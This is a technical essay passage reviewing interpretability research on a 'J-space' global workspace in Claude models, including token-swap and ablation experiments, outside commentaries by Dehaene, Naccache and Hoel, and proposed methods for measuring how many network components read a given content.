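The 28% shows that the remainder matters for reasoning, and the drop to 6% suggests that it works mostly by changing the J-space at later layers. However, besides blocking that route, clamping keeps the original content, say China, in the J-space while the remainder represents France. The result therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides a J-space that still represents China. It doesn't show whether a downstream component would use the remainder if the J-space represented neither country.

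Facts about legs and countries are stored in the weights, so a transplant cannot show whether the model uses the content or only forwards it. Arithmetic avoids this problem. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens on Sonnet 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then the answer 49. Swapping 42 for 63 changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 · 2 + 7. If later components had only forwarded the swapped number, the answer would have been 63 both times. They instead combined it with the remaining steps of the calculation, which He and Wu call recombination.

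Some of the same calculation happens outside the J-space. Swapping the J-lens coordinates for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition does not go through the J-space, even though its result appears there.

### One language label, four tasks

The next experiment holds a content fixed and varies the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a short passage whose language was evident but never named, then set one of four kinds of task. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case they swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language, at the positions of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the results were:

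| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answer in essentially every report and flexible inference trial, but had little effect on continuation or detection. A successful lens readout, like a successful probe, therefore does not show that the model is using a state in the current run, even though the lens is built from causal effects.

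This example also shows one content in more than one form. The model has to use the fact that the passage is in Spanish to continue it in Spanish, but it does not need the label "Spanish" for that. It uses the label to report the language, recall authors, translate and name currencies, and it uses another state, or the Spanish words themselves, to continue the passage.

The swap covered only the question, so the model could have continued the passage from the untouched states at the passage's own positions. The result shows that continuation does not depend on the label at the question, but the model may still use the label elsewhere.

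### Counting characters

In the line-width experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it with correct line breaks, the model has to keep track of the number of characters in a line. In other versions, they asked the model for that number or for the first letter of its name. The swap changed the J-lens coordinates at every position, replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties.

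When the model was only continuing one such passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length, it answered "46", numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65", one less than the exact counterpart. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", numbers appeared at more positions, and the swap changed the answer to "S", as in "sixty". Eleven passages gave the same pattern.

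The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping coordinates that are close to zero will rarely change anything. It is more informative that the count entered the J-space when a question required it. The model uses the count in both cases, but the count takes a form that supports report and further reasoning only when a question calls for it.

Other contents behave the same way. When the model had to predict the next word of a sentence that called for an adjective, it chose one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same sentence.

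They also tested whether instructions change the part of the state outside the J-space. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" ranked much higher in the lens, but a probe for Python restricted to that part of the state stayed near its baseline. Across four such properties, real examples moved these probes by three to six standard deviations. The J-space and the rest of the state can thus vary separately. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for tense while "past" remained far down the lens's list.

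### Removing the J-space

To find out what depends on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents at every position by setting the state's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They spared any token that was among the ten most likely next words in the intact run, so that the ablation would impair reasoning rather than the ability to say a word. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

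Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Ablation had much less effect on next-word predictions in ordinary text. The predictions that did change had often depended on an unstated fact about the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

They then compared fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had almost no effect on five: multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammatical acceptability. On seven others, performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, which the model solved with written steps in one and directly in the other. Ablation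 did much less damage when the model wrote out the steps. They attribute this to the written steps containing intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

The paper describes the split as one between automatic and flexible processing, but the tasks also differ in format. In the five robust tasks, the model chooses among options or copies a phrase, while in the seven fragile ones it must produce its own answer. Trivia questions often need only one fact, and the paper elsewhere lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not need the J-space. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask the same trivia questions with and without answer options.

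Another ablation shows that the same content can serve different purposes at different depths. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the early middle layers barely affected naming the implied country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. The early state therefore helps the model avoid the word. A similar push against another country's vector had a smaller effect.

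### A lens built around one consumer

The method starts from only one component that uses contents, the final readout that produces words, so it can make two kinds of error. It would give a J-lens vector to a content that only the final readout uses, although that content would not be globally available. It might also give no vector to a content that many components use but the network never prepares to mention. The reasoning and language experiments rule out the first error for the contents they tested, since swapping the states affected calculations and recall as well as the word itself. They do not rule out the second, because the line count during continuation shows that an unmentioned content can guide behaviour from outside the J-space, and nobody has measured how many components read it there.

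Block's account makes this limit more serious, because speech is the least important of his three conditions for access. An instrument that starts from speech finds contents that meet that condition, and researchers then have to test for the other two.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that a language model acts only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary is convenient for its components. They predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. This can be tested, but the Jacobian lens would need a different output.

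The lens also shows only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". To cover longer words, the researchers built a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the states at the end of those passages, centred them and adjusted for correlations between dimensions. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, because it also relies on correlation with the coming word.

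A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "France" in the lens could mean that the story takes place in France, that the traveller was born there, or that someone has just compared another country with it. The word alone therefore doesn't establish the content "the country is France". A swap can help, since a change in the answer about the story's currency implies that "France" was serving as the story's country.

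### What may be missing from the early layers

The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92. After that, the lens mainly shows the next word. Either the early layers hold no workspace contents, or they hold them in a form the lens cannot read, because an average linear map from such an early layer to the end of the network is a poor approximation.

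To test whether layer 38 marks a real change, they replaced a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state varied smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the boundary is probably a real feature of the network. The result doesn't show that earlier layers lack available contents, since a component could also read a mixed state.

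### The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. Because their theory equates global availability with consciousness, they take this as a step toward machine consciousness. Their reading is expert but not detached, because their theory inspired the experiments and they discussed drafts with the team.

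They raise four differences from the brain. The first concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a content into the workspace. Their first draft said that the paper had not shown this, and they proposed presenting graded stimuli. The Anthropic team later added an analysis of mixed countries, which partly addresses this objection.

The J-space can hold about 25 active vectors, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, but many of these vectors may describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the lens at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache regard this smaller number as closer to the true amount of content.

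Third, the J-space consists of directions in ordinary units, while their theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. Fourth, a transformer has no self-sustaining loops of activity, though they note that successive layers and the words that the model writes and rereads may partly compensate.

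They also proposed tests from research on people. One is trace conditioning, in which a person or animal has to connect two events separated by a gap in time. They say this requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words came between the first and last, but not when the two were adjacent. If this holds up, it will be direct evidence that the J-space helps keep a content usable over time, which the swaps do not test.

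### Hoel's objection that the measure cannot fail

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is far more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that the lens measures "smeared reportability", a tendency to affect the output averaged over contexts. He thinks a workspace defined without modules and feedback is little more than reportability. He gives each result a deflationary reading, in which ignition is only the model settling on an interpretation and broadcast only means that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information. He suggests the J-space might simply be a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output, which accumulates across layers.

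Hoel's charge that the measure cannot be falsified concerns consciousness. A theory predicts which contents are conscious, and an experimenter checks the prediction against some other sign, usually verbal report. If the theory identifies conscious contents by their tendency to produce reports, the prediction and the check come from the same source and can never disagree. He calls this strict dependency.

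This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the J-space to decide whether Claude is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, though they present the J-space as an analogue of conscious access. Global availability is a claim about which components can use which contents. It does not face the same problem, because the evidence for it need not come from reports. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" could have changed the name of the language without changing the author or the currency. The remainder could have redirected two-step reasoning as often as the J-space component did. Either result would have counted against the claim.

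The arithmetic result is also evidence against the idea that the J-space is only a gradual conversion into output. Replacing 42 with 63 gave a different answer from replacing 21 with 63, and neither answer was 63. Hoel's reading does fit the last layers, where the lens converges on the next word.

Hoel's worry still applies, in a milder form, to how the paper treats negative results. If a swap fails, the model may be using the content in a form that no single token names. If a task survives ablation, it may be automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automaticity could be defined operationally as independence from the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will engage it. Researchers could make the claim easier to falsify by classifying tasks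 as flexible or automatic on other grounds before running the ablation.

### Models other than Claude

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. But the method needs only gradients, so it can run on any open-weight model. Anthropic has published its code and helped set up a demonstration on open models at Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. This partial replication is evidence that the J-space is not peculiar to Claude.

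Researchers also don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size or when it develops during training. The original experiments found it in a model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, so next-word prediction alone can produce it. Those experiments used large models. A small open model might have a weaker J-space, or none, so a failed replication there would not by itself refute the results on Claude.

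## Counting the consumers: measures of breadth

Every component of a transformer reads the same shared state, so later components can access whatever an early component writes there. But a content in the state isn't necessarily globally available, because a component responds only to what its weights pick out. GPT-2 small keeps 768 numbers for each position. Each of its attention heads takes 64 weighted sums of them to form a query and 64 to form a key, which together determine where the head attends, and another 64 to form the value, the information it brings back. A head can therefore respond to at most 192 independent directions and is unaffected by the other 576 or more. An MLP layer in the same model takes 3,072 weighted sums, enough to respond to every direction, but it may respond to some so weakly that its output hardly changes.

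Breadth is the share of eligible consumers that a content affects. Researchers can estimate it from the tasks the content influences, the weights components use to read the content, or the components' responses when the content changes.

### One swap, sixteen functions

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens coordinate swap on sixteen functions, each of which takes a concept and returns something related to it, as "the currency of" takes France to the euro. If one word direction carries a concept to everything that uses it, the same swap should change the answers of all sixteen to fit the new concept. The answer changed this way in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

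Many swaps fail as one would expect when the state holds a concept only weakly. The swap exchanges the coefficients of two word vectors, so it can put in no more of the new concept than there was of the old one. Suppose a component changes its answer only when the coefficient for China is at least 1. If the coefficients for France and China start at (2, 0), the swap gives (0, 2), and the answer changes. If they start at (0.6, 0), the swap gives (0, 0.6), which is too little for China, and the component may still be receiving "France" from the part of the state outside the J-space or from the word itself. Doubling the change gives (−0.6, 1.2), which is enough. If the coefficient for France starts at 0.3, even the doubled swap raises China only to 0.6, so the answer stays the same.

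When a swap fails on a weakly loaded concept, the swap may have been too small, or the model may be using the concept in a form that the word direction does not capture. Success that rises steadily with the size of the original coefficient would favour the first explanation. Doubling the swap is a cruder remedy, because it takes the state outside its normal range. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, an untouched signal is 1, an ordinary swap fully reverses it to −1, and a doubled swap takes it to −3. Some of the 25 extra successes may therefore depend on a signal that no ordinary text would produce.

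The total also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across functions. If each function had twelve trials, 76 successes could come from seven functions that nearly always worked and nine that never did, or from all sixteen working about five times each. A breakdown by function is needed to tell whether a concept serves a few purposes reliably or many purposes some of the time.

The three-consumer experiment in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* used a stricter standard, counting a trial only if all three consumers gave their own hybrid answers. This standard gets harder to meet as consumers are added. If failures are independent, a joint rate of 84% for three consumers means that each succeeds about 94% of the time. Sixteen equally reliable consumers would all succeed in only 37% of trials. Joint rates are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same number of consumers.

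A test across tasks is good evidence that a content serves many purposes, which is half of the definition of global availability. But like ablation and ordinary patching, it doesn't show how many parts of the network read the content.

### What the weights can read

A more direct approach is to look at the weights with which components read the state. An MLP layer begins by computing n weighted sums of the state, with weight vectors w₁ to w_n. A small push of size ε along a unit vector v changes the first sum by ε(w₁ · v), the second by ε(w₂ · v), and so on. The simplest measure of the layer's sensitivity to v, or gain, is the length of this list of changes divided by ε:

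gain(v) = √((w₁ · v)² + (w₂ · v)² + … + (w_n · v)²)

A fuller version measures how much the layer's output changes, which includes the effect of its nonlinear step. For a random direction, the average squared gain is the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors divided by d, the number of entries in the state. Gurnee and colleagues report that in the middle layers, the MLP gain is about ten times as large for J-lens directions as for random directions.

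The same calculation works for the four-component example if we treat A to D as one layer. The entry s1 has weight 1 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, so its gain is √(1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 2.4. The gain is 1 for s2, 0 for s3 and about 1.4 for s4. The typical value for a random direction is √(9/4) = 1.5. Gain separates s2, which C reads, from s3, which nothing reads, and neither zeroing nor patching one entry at a time could do this.

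Gain measures total sensitivity, so a single component with a weight of 2.4 on s1 would give the same result as the three that actually read it. To estimate the number of readers, an experimenter has to calculate the gain for each component separately and count those above the random level.

Random directions are also a weak control. The state varies almost not at all along most of them, and training is unlikely to make a network use them. The lens also selects directions for their average effect on the final state, and part of that effect passes through the MLP layers, so the method partly selects for high gain. A stricter control would use directions along which the state varies as much as it does along the lens directions, such as those found by probes for contents that the model does not seem to mention.

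Even with the best control, gain measures only the capacity to read a content. Suppose a hidden value in an MLP layer is max(0, v · h − 5), and v · h never exceeds 3 on any text. The hidden value is then always 0, even though the weights read v at full strength. If some ordinary text did bring v · h above 5, the same weights would make the content available. Gain is therefore useful for finding candidate consumers, but an experimenter has to run the network to see whether they ever respond.

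### Broadcast heads

For a content to reach components at other positions, attention heads have to carry it there. A head's contribution at position t is

output_t = a_t1 · W_OV h_1 + a_t2 · W_OV h_2 + … + a_tt · W_OV h_t

where a_t1 to a_tt are the attention weights, h_1 to h_t are the states at positions up to t, and W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head takes from a state and in what form it writes it. The product v · (W_OV v) is a simple score for copying. If it is large and positive, the head writes the content back along the direction in which it found it, so components that could read the content at the old position can read it at the new one too. The average score over random directions is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries divided by d, which gives a baseline for each head. These scores describe the weights alone. The attention weights vary with the text, and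 a head that copies a direction perfectly moves nothing if it attends elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues identified a set of "broadcast heads" that distribute J-space contents in this way. When they ablated these heads, reports of an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. This is strong evidence that the heads form most of the route from where the concept entered to where the model reports it. A proper control ablates the same number of other heads in the same layers, because removing any large group of heads may disturb the model's answers.

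The result is weaker evidence about the number of consumers, because it covers only reporting, the use on which the lens is based. Ablating the same heads during calculation, translation and recall would show whether those uses depend on the same route. A broadcast head only forwards a content, so it is not a consumer itself. It increases the number of components that could become consumers, but only one component, or none, might read the copies.

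### A breadth score for components

The most direct measure changes a content and checks each possible consumer. It relies on path patching, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents as a general way to test claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. The experimenter chooses a content, lists the components that could receive it, and changes the content in the input of one component at a time. For each component, the experimenter records the average size of the change in its output over many prompts, then repeats the measurement with random patches of the same length. The score is

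breadth = (consumers that change more than under random patches) / (eligible consumers)

In the four-component example, giving s1 the other country's value changes the outputs of A, B and C by 2 in every run and leaves the output of D the same. A random patch of the same length, applied across all four combinations of country and period, changes the outputs of A, B and C by less than 2 on average, so all three count as consumers.

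| Patch | Components that change | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A, B, C | 3 of 4 |
| s2 | none | 0 of 4 |
| s3 | none | 0 of 4 |
| s2, with s1 already set to zero | C | 1 of 4 |
| s3, with s1 already set to zero | none | 0 of 4 |
| s1, s2 and s3 together | A, B, C | 3 of 4 |

The country as a whole has a breadth of 3 of 4. The period, which only s4 carries, has a breadth of 2 of 4 because B and D read it.

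The zero for s2 is a false negative. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains how such cases arise when a decision depends on the weighted sum of several carriers. Patching a carrier shifts the sum by the carrier's weight times the difference between its donor and recipient values. Ablating it shifts the sum by its weight times its recipient value. Either intervention flips the decision only if the shift is larger than the margin, which is the distance between the sum and the decision threshold.

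In a French story, C computes 2 · 1 + 1 = 3, so its margin is 3. Patching s1 shifts the sum by −4 and flips the output, while zeroing s1 or patching s2 shifts it by only −2, which doesn't. With s1 zeroed, the margin is 1, so patching s2 flips the output. The paper describes the same pattern in a trained network. A patch at one site pushed the output past the donor's, although the network still answered most inputs correctly after weight-level ablation at that site.

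One remedy is to record the sum inside C instead of C's output. Patching s2 lowers the sum from 3 to 1, which shows that C reads s2 without removing anything. But this method counts a component as a consumer even when the content makes no difference to anything it writes. Removing the other carriers first is better suited to measuring global availability, because it shows what the component would do with the content when the content matters.

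That requires knowing which carriers to remove. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives a measure of whether two connections into the same component interact:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

In a French story, C outputs 1 when only one of s1 and s2 is zero, and 0 when both are. The separate effects are 0 and 0 and the joint effect is −1, so the interaction is −1. Any value other than zero means that testing the connections one at a time gives an incomplete picture, but a value of zero doesn't guarantee a complete one. For example, patching both entries with the other country's values flips C just as patching s1 alone does, so the interaction for patching is −2 − (−2) − 0 = 0. Testing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 300 senders form 44,850 pairs.

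The random patches are essential in a transformer because almost any change to the state has some effect on every later component. Most components normalise the state before they read it, so a patch that lengthens the state also slightly weakens everything else in it. If any change counted, every content would have a breadth near 100%. The random patches should therefore match the real one in both size and effect on the state's length.

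Suppose a component counts as a consumer when its change exceeds that from 95% of random patches. About 5% of components, or 15 out of 300, will then pass by chance even for a direction that no component reads. A content's breadth is therefore meaningful only when compared with this chance level or corrected for the number of components tested.

### Choices that change the result

Two careful experimenters can get very different breadth scores for the same content, partly because they may count different units. Suppose a content can reach ten more layers of 30 heads each, and twelve heads spread across three of those layers read it. Its breadth is then 4% of the heads but 30% of the attention layers.

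The score depends just as much on which components count as eligible consumers. At the position where the content appears, every later head and MLP layer can read it directly. At later positions, attention heads can read it directly, but MLP layers can read it only after a head has brought it over. Counting those MLP layers as direct consumers would lower the score by adding many components that could not respond. It is less clear whether to count components that do nothing on the chosen prompts. A head that specialises in computer code may use a content in programs but not in stories. Leaving it out makes the score describe one kind of text, while keeping it in requires the experimenter to test programs as well.

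The patch also has to contain everything that carries the content. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested a model on questions that required applying a table of made-up rules to the language of a passage. Each prompt had its own table, so a patch that carried the donor's language should produce a specific wrong answer, the one the recipient's table gives for the donor's language. Patching the shared state at layer 42 raised the rate of such answers by 0.425. Patching all fourteen attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 raised it by only 0.025, which was within the margin of error.

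Those fourteen outputs may still have been relevant. The paper notes that outputs substituted together may be inconsistent with one another, and concludes that the answer depends on what has accumulated in the state. Measuring breadth by patching single senders could therefore reveal almost no consumers of a content that the accumulated state carries clearly. It is safer to change the content in the whole state that each consumer reads.

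The remaining choice is the direction along which to change it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the Jacobian lens to the Mamba family of models, treats success at decoding a content and success at intervening on it as related but separate empirical questions. This distinction affects a breadth score because, if the chosen direction decodes "France" well but consumers read a slightly different one, the score will be too low for all of them.

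### Direct and indirect consumers

A change in one component's output spreads to others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore splits the effect of patching a component into a direct and an indirect part. It measures the direct effect by replacing the component's output in the state just before the final normalisation, so that no later layer processes the change. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct one.

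The same split applies to each consumer. If a currency component reads the country and raises the score of "euro", and ten later components respond only to that score, ordinary patching of the country yields a count of eleven consumers, while patching only the direct paths from the country yields a count of one.

Which consumers count as direct depends on which components are held fixed during patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, used a version of path patching that holds the other attention heads at their original values but lets the MLP layers recompute. This removes every path to the receiver that passes through another head, but still counts paths through MLP layers as direct. If an MLP layer turns "France" into "euro" and a head reads the result, this version would list the head as a direct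 consumer of the country, whereas holding the MLP layers fixed as well would exclude it.

Holding everything fixed undercounts the consumers, because it cuts off components that read a copy of the country made by a broadcast head. Those components use the same content at a different position. The best compromise is to let heads that only copy the content respond normally and hold every other component fixed. This requires first establishing which heads are copying, for instance by checking that a head's output carries the same country as its input over a range of texts.

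### How many is "many"

No theory specifies how many consumers a content must reach to count as globally available. The share of eligible components is a poor basis for setting a threshold, because a content that reaches 5% of the components in a large model may serve more purposes than one that reaches 50% in a small model. A relative standard is more defensible. The experimenter can measure the breadth of many contents in the same network that account for similar amounts of the state's variation, and report where the content in question ranks among them. A content with a breadth of 4% may be unusually broad if most others have less than 1%.

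The definition also requires different purposes, and a plain count ignores this. One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the effective number of species in a sample as

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

Here p₁ to p_k would be the shares of consumers that serve each of k purposes. If ten consumers supply the currency, ten the capital and ten the language, then N = 3. If 48 of 50 consumers copy the country to the end of the prompt, one supplies the currency and one supplies the capital, then N is about 1.08, because nearly all of them do the same thing.

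The weakness of this correction is that someone has to sort the consumers by purpose. The experimenter could ablate each consumer and record which tasks the network does worse on, instead of relying on an impression of what the component is for, although redundancy can hide its role. The result also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the purposes. For example, supplying a country's currency and supplying its capital could count as two purposes, or as the single purpose of recalling facts about a country.

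### Published measures

No published index appears to count the components that read a content, although several measures are similar enough to be mistaken for one. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) proposes a single number for workspace-like behaviour in language models, intended to detect ignition. A linear probe at each layer tries to recover a grammatical or semantic property, and the index is the steepness β of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probe's accuracy from the first layer to the last. β averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for state-space models such as Mamba, which have no attention heads. In a control with shuffled labels, it averaged 11.8.

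The index therefore measures how abruptly a content becomes decodable. It has no term for what reads the content afterwards, so an entry like s3 that suddenly became accurate in layer 10 would score highly even with no consumers. The values are also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range within 4.39/β layers, which is about 0.03 layers for a β of 130.0, 0.06 for 68.7 and 0.37 for 11.8. Probes exist only at whole layers, so the data can barely distinguish such curves from a jump between one layer and the next. Rahbar does report that the gap between the two kinds of model widens when the fits that hit the upper limit for β are left out.

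Sparse autoencoders split a state into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removes one feature at a time wherever it is active and records how the scores of the possible next words change. The removal always subtracts along the same direction, but its effect on the scores can vary with the context because later layers process the change differently. A feature whose removal has very different effects in different contexts is a good candidate for having several uses. Since the effects are measured at the final output, they cannot show whether one later component or many produced the variation.

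*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes what a feature reads, meaning the input it responds to, from what it writes. It compares the feature's weights with the model's embedding and unembedding matrices to predict which input words activate the feature and which output words it promotes, then tests these predictions by intervening. To measure breadth, one would instead compare the direction the feature writes with the reading weights of each later head and MLP layer, then patch the connections with the largest overlap to see which ones transmit the feature's signal on real text. This would keep the number of patches manageable, since a model with hundreds of eligible consumers might have only a few dozen whose weights overlap with the feature more than expected by chance.
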